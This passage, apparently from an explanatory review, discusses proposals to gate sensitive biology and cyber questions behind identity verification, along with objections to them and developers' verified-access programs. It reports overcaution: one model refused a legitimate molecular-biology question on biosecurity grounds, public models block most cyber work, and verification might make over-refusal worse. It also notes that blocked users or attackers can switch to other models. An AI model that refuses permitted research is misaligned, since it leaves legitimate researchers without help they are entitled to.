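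Wybitul argues that offering identity verification for requests a developer already refuses can only make users better off, because they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are and get an answer. Requiring verification for questions that models now answer is more of a trade-off. It would make it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from many ordinary-looking questions, but legitimate users would lose time. Wybitul estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of queries would be affected, and that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. The share of all queries affected doesn't measure the burden on virologists, who might need verification for most of their work.

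There are several replies to the proposal:

- Linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Wybitul suggests clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect users' identities.
- Some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, so the system could shut out legitimate researchers. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving some people by hand in the meantime.
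- Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs, which would make it hard to restrict without requiring proof from a great many people.
- A credential shows who someone is or what training they have, not what they intend. A malicious insider could pass the check, and so could someone with a stolen account.

Verification also controls access to only one developer's models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about removing human cells from patient samples before analysing the samples' DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. An expert molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. The test covered only one question, but it shows that a blocked researcher may switch to another model,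 and an attacker could do the same.

Developers are adopting verified access anyway. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners. In computer security, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Approved teams get classifiers that block less than Anthropic's generally available models, which block most cyber work.

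Verified access still requires good boundary examples. The system has to recognise which risk category an answer belongs to, so it needs several boundaries instead of one, and Wybitul's methods for classifying content this way remain untested. Verification could also make over-refusal worse for everyone else, because a developer has less reason to fix wrongful refusals in the public model once approved specialists have their own route. Students and independent researchers without an institution would still have to use the public model.
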